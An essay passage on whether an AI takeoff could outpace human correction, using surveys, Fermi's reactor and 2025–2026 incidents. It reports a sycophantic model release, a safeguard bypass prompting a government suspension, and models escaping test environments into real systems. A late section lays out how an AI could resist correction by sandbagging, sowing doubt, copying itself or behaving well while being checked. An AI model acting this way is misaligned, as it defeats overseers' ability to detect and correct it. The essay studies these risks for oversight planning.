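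Like METR's time horizon, these measurements show how fast AI is progressing but not how far it still has to go, so they can't be used to work out how long a takeoff would last. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. It is also unknown what loss a superintelligence would have, or whether that loss would need to be lower than that of today's models.

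### What experts said in surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed about 550 experts in four groups, including the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and received 170 replies. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75% chance that they would within thirty.

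Most of these experts therefore doubted that takeoff would be fast, but didn't dismiss the possibility. The survey can't show how many believed in an overnight takeoff, because one night and twenty-three months both fall within two years. The respondents also answered before modern language models existed, so their estimates are better evidence of what people thought then than of what will happen.

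AI Impacts asked about the feedback loop more directly in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them judged an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. More than half of this group gave it at least an even chance of being broadly correct. But the argument is about technological progress in general, and someone who expects the acceleration to take four years could still agree with it.

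## How fast takeoff must be to outpace correction

Takeoff outpaces correction when the warning window is shorter than the correction time. If *W* is the window and *C* is the correction time, the condition is

*W < C*

There is no single speed at which a takeoff outpaces correction. The time available depends on how long the takeoff lasts and how early people can see the danger, and the time needed depends on what has gone wrong and what would fix it. An eight-month takeoff could leave plenty of time to withdraw a faulty product but far too little to set up a regulator.

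### The steps of correction and the time they need

Correction time is the total time people take to detect a problem, decide what to do, act, and confirm that the remedy worked. Detection runs from the first usable sign until somebody recognises it. Deciding includes investigating, arguing and getting any permission needed. Acting might mean withdrawing a model, retraining it or passing a law. Confirmation counts because people who learn that a remedy failed after the point of no return can't try another.

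People can save time by overlapping the steps, for instance by drafting a law while an investigation continues. They can also gain time with a temporary measure. If a company switches off a dangerous system within a day, it can spend months on the repair, as long as the system stays off and no competitor's system is on course to cause the same problem.

In a two-year takeoff that reaches the point of no return on its last day, people might recognise the danger after 20 months, leaving four months to decide, act and confirm. A company that can withdraw a model in days has ample time. A government that needs three years to pass a law would finish 32 months too late. To finish in time, it would have to start a year before the takeoff began.

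Earlier detection gives people more time to respond, even if the takeoff is just as fast. If they recognise the danger after eight months instead of 20, they have 16 months left instead of four. The following table compares takeoffs of different lengths, assuming it takes five days to withdraw a model, three weeks to repair and test it, and three years to pass a law.

| Takeoff | People recognise the danger after | Time left | Withdraw a model? | Repair and test it? | Pass a law? |
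|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 5 years | 5 years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ten years | 8 years and 4 months | 20 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two years | 20 months | 4 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eight months | 6 months and 20 days | 40 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eight hours | 6 hours and 40 minutes | 80 minutes | No | No | No |

In an eight-hour takeoff, only safeguards already in place could help, as Bostrom argued about his category of fast takeoffs. Developers could install an automatic cut-off, limit which computers the system can reach, or keep someone on duty with the authority to shut it down. These might work within minutes because people would have made the difficult decisions beforehand.

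### Why the window depends on visibility

If nobody can see anything wrong until the last moment, there is no warning, however long the takeoff lasts. The commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 post who thought six months might be too short had such a hidden AI in mind. Another commenter equated a hard takeoff with one that comes without warning. By that standard, a hidden takeoff lasting ten years would be hard, while an obvious one lasting three months might not be. Most people don't use the term this way, but the chance of correcting an AI depends more on warning than on the takeoff's duration.

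The window also differs between groups. Engineers inside a company might see alarming test results in the third month of a two-year takeoff, while regulators hear about them in the eighteenth. That leaves 21 months to respond if the engineers can stop the project, but six if only the regulators can.

Even a visible sign may not convince anyone. A strange test result could mean that a model is dangerous or that the test is faulty, and people usually want more evidence before they give up something valuable. Waiting for that evidence uses up the time left to correct the problem, but acting on every faint sign leads to false alarms. After several false alarms, people may respond more slowly to a real one.

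### The Chicago reactor

Fermi's reactor is also an example of quick correction, because its builders could predict the danger. In Yudkowsky's account, Fermi had calculated that the pile of uranium and graphite would sustain a chain reaction once it reached the 57th layer of bricks. While adding that layer, the team inserted wooden rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons.

On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team pulled one control rod out six inches at a time. After each step the neutron level rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered another twelve inches and said that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes, rising about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before the team shut the reaction down.

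At that rate, the neutron level would rise by about 19% in the 30 seconds someone might take to push the rod back in. If every neutron had come out promptly, the level would have doubled twenty times in two seconds, in theory about a million-fold rise. The pile would probably have been ruined before anyone could reach the rod, even though pushing it in would still have taken only 30 seconds.

Fermi's team had also done most of the detecting and deciding in advance, because they knew which reading to expect and what to do when it came. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that this understanding prevented a disaster. The reactor was under the stands of a university sports ground in the middle of a city and had no containment building, but Fermi understood how close he was to a much faster reaction and went no further.

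The supplement acknowledges that Fermi could have been wrong. An unknown effect might have raised the multiplication factor from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could throw in emergency cadmium. A similar surprise occurred in the Castle Bravo bomb test, where the explosion was three times as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted because a form of lithium they thought was inert reacted.

Yudkowsky used the reactor to explain reinvested growth and said he wasn't arguing by analogy. He pointed out that uranium bricks don't try to push a control rod back out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons. An AI pursuing a goal, however, might treat an attempt to stop it as an obstacle to get around.

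The comparison fails in another way, because Fermi could follow the danger on instruments that recorded the neutron level continuously, while AI developers have no single measure of how dangerous a system is. They also can't predict its behaviour nearly as well as Fermi could predict his reactor's, so they often have to discover a problem before they can start deciding what to do about it.

### Response times in 2025 and 2026

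OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a dated account of a correction that took about five days. On Thursday 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Staff spent two days monitoring the model and reading user feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

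Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The correction took longer than five days if counted from the testers' remarks. The trial also shows that some faults are hard to detect, because users may not complain about a model that flatters them.

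In June 2026 the US government had two models withdrawn even faster. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an order to cut off all foreign nationals arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded when access ended by running a script that kept sending Fable 5 a greeting. The model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

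In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains how the government could move so quickly. The Commerce Department had probably used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs. Anthropic also ran Fable 5 on servers it controlled, so it could cut off every user at once. No company could do the same with a model people had already downloaded.

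Restoring the models took much longer. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A government centre tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

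These dates show how fast the government could act, but not whether it was right to. Rozenshtein sets out the two sides. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Depending on which account is right, the government either stopped a dangerous product three days after its release or cut off hundreds of millions of people because of a false alarm.

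A hasty order can also hinder the repair. This one covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that some of the researchers needed to fix the problem could lose access to the model under such a control.

Detection can take far longer than any of this. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered another company's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

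In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. It had happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August, roughly seven months later. The models hadn't tried to conceal their actions. Finding the first three incidents took a day once somebody looked, so nearly all the delay came before the search began. An eight-month takeoff that started alongside the January incident would have been almost over before anyone noticed the first sign.

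Working out what had gone wrong took even longer. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were mainly an operational failure, because its staff had told the models they were in a simulation while a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Someone who relied on the first explanation might have fixed the test environment without correcting the models' behaviour.

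The company had not fully corrected that behaviour either. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that on 31 August, 39 days after stopping its tests, the company announced an end to its pause on outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

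Legislation is slower than all of these. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models like the one behind it. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, over four years after the proposal. The Act was meant to regulate a whole industry, and an emergency law could be faster. But a government that expects to write its first rules during a two-year takeoff would have to move much faster than the EU did.

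As with the reactor, the growth that takes place during a correction depends on its length and on the doubling time. If *D* is the doubling time, ability grows by a factor of

*2^(C/D)*

before the correction is complete. If some measure of an AI's ability doubles every four months, it rises by about 11% during a 19-day correction, more than threefold in seven months and about 860-fold in 39 months. If it doubles every week instead, 19 days are enough for a rise of more than sixfold. A remedy that people designed for the original system may not work on the much stronger one that exists by the time they finish.

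### When a system resists correction

None of the models in these cases resisted being withdrawn. OpenAI still had the earlier version of GPT-4o and could put it back when people noticed that the new one was too flattering. Anthropic could stop serving Fable 5 from the computers it controlled.

An AI that wanted to avoid correction could lengthen every step. It might perform badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which would delay detection. It could give people plausible reasons to doubt the evidence while they decided what to do. If it had copied itself to other computers, switching off one copy would no longer be enough. It could behave well while people checked whether their remedy had worked, then return to its original aim. It might also bring the point of no return forward, leaving less time for correction.

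If the warning window is 100 days and a problem normally takes ten days to detect and 30 to fix, people would finish with 60 days to spare. If the takeoff is just as fast but the AI hides the problem for the first 80 days, they would have only 20 days left for a fix that takes 30, and would finish ten days too late.

However, an AI that pretends to be weak can't openly use its best abilities, so it may gain influence more slowly. People might use the extra time to improve their tests and detect the deception, but the delay doesn't help if they have no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

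Confirmation can be difficult even when a model isn't deliberately resisting it. Anthropic's September assessment found no evidence that any model had tried to evade oversight, but Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm from its incident when investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answers. The two newer models took harmful actions in the simulation only after stating that their surroundings weren't real. They were correct, so Anthropic was cautious about using the results to predict what they would do outside a test. If a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

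For the same reason, Yudkowsky's phrase "fast relative to human experience" doesn't set a fixed limit. A takeoff of a few months might be slow enough for people to correct a visible fault in a cooperative system, while one of several years could be too fast if the AI hides its aims well. The gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could outpace correction even without a fast takeoff.

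### Institutions built for slower change

How long people need to decide depends partly on institutions that have their own timetables. To illustrate the problem, Forethought's paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion imagines the technological and political changes of the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In this scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

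If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. But if technology advanced ten times faster, people still couldn't think, talk and learn ten times faster. Forethought compares this to technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act before they understood it.

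Many institutions also have fixed schedules. A parliament may meet for only part of the year, and voters may wait several years for the next election. At ten times the usual rate of progress, a law that takes 39 months to pass would arrive after 32 years' worth of technological change. Forethought's scenario is a century of progress in less than a decade, which is slower than an overnight takeoff or even one that takes a year.

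These are thought experiments, and they may make governments seem slower than they would be in an emergency. The June 2026 order took effect immediately, but it relied on existing powers and only required one company to block access. A government would find it harder to create a new agency, hire experts and agree on rules with other countries as quickly.

Governments can do some of that work before a takeoff begins. Forethought recommends designing institutions early, removing rules that would prevent officials from using advanced AI, and improving officials' understanding so that they need less time to catch up in a crisis. These measures would mainly speed up decision-making, and governments could take them without knowing when a takeoff will begin.

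After its dispute with the government, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies to draft a shared way to rate how serious a method of bypassing a model's safeguards is. Companies and officials had none at the time. The system would rate each method by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says it would begin temporary countermeasures in the most severe cases as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

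Companies might still disagree about ratings on a shared scale, but they would be arguing about one method and wouldn't first have to agree on what counts as serious. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch for reports at all hours, which could matter a great deal if a takeoff lasted days. If a report arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday morning, the company has lost more than two days before it starts to decide what to do.

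### Using AI to speed up correction

Responses may be faster in a future takeoff than they are today, because AI could speed up correction as well as research. It has already made some detection much faster. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending ten minutes on each would need about 770 working years. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

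However, the company's first search in July had also relied on AI, and it missed the set of records containing the January incident because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that those tests had internet access. A faster search doesn't help much if people leave out the relevant records.

An AI monitor can also make the same mistake as the system it is watching. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor concluded from this reasoning that nobody was suffering real harm. The same monitors would have caught the other two incidents that the company examined in depth. Separate monitors, designed to block harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Using several kinds of monitor is therefore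 safer than running many copies of one.

Bottlenecks limit correction just as they limit research. In a hypothetical case, correcting a problem takes people 100 days: 60 to detect it, 20 to decide what to do, 15 to act and five to confirm that the fix worked. If AI cuts detection to one day and changes nothing else, the total falls to 41 days. If AI makes every step except the decision instantaneous, correction still takes 20 days.

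The same AI may also be shortening the takeoff. Before AI sped up research, a 150-day warning window would have left people enough time to complete the original 100-day correction. If faster research cuts the window to 30 days, the correction comes too late, even though it now takes only 41 days.

Forethought expects AI advisers to help considerably with difficult decisions, but thinks that human brains and institutional schedules will still limit how fast people can make good ones. It also argues that some dangers will arrive before anyone has a superintelligence they can trust to deal with them. People could avoid the delay by letting AI make the decisions. That may be reasonable for an automatic cut-off with a clear trigger, but it is much riskier when the decision is whether to trust another AI, since the AI deciding might have the same fault as the one it is judging.

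A better approach might be to test each generation of AI thoroughly and then use it to check the next, but this also depends on how quickly new generations arrive. If testing takes three weeks and a new generation arrives every three months, people can finish testing one monitor before they need another. If a new generation arrives every week, they must either trust a monitor they haven't finished testing or rely on one that is several generations behind.
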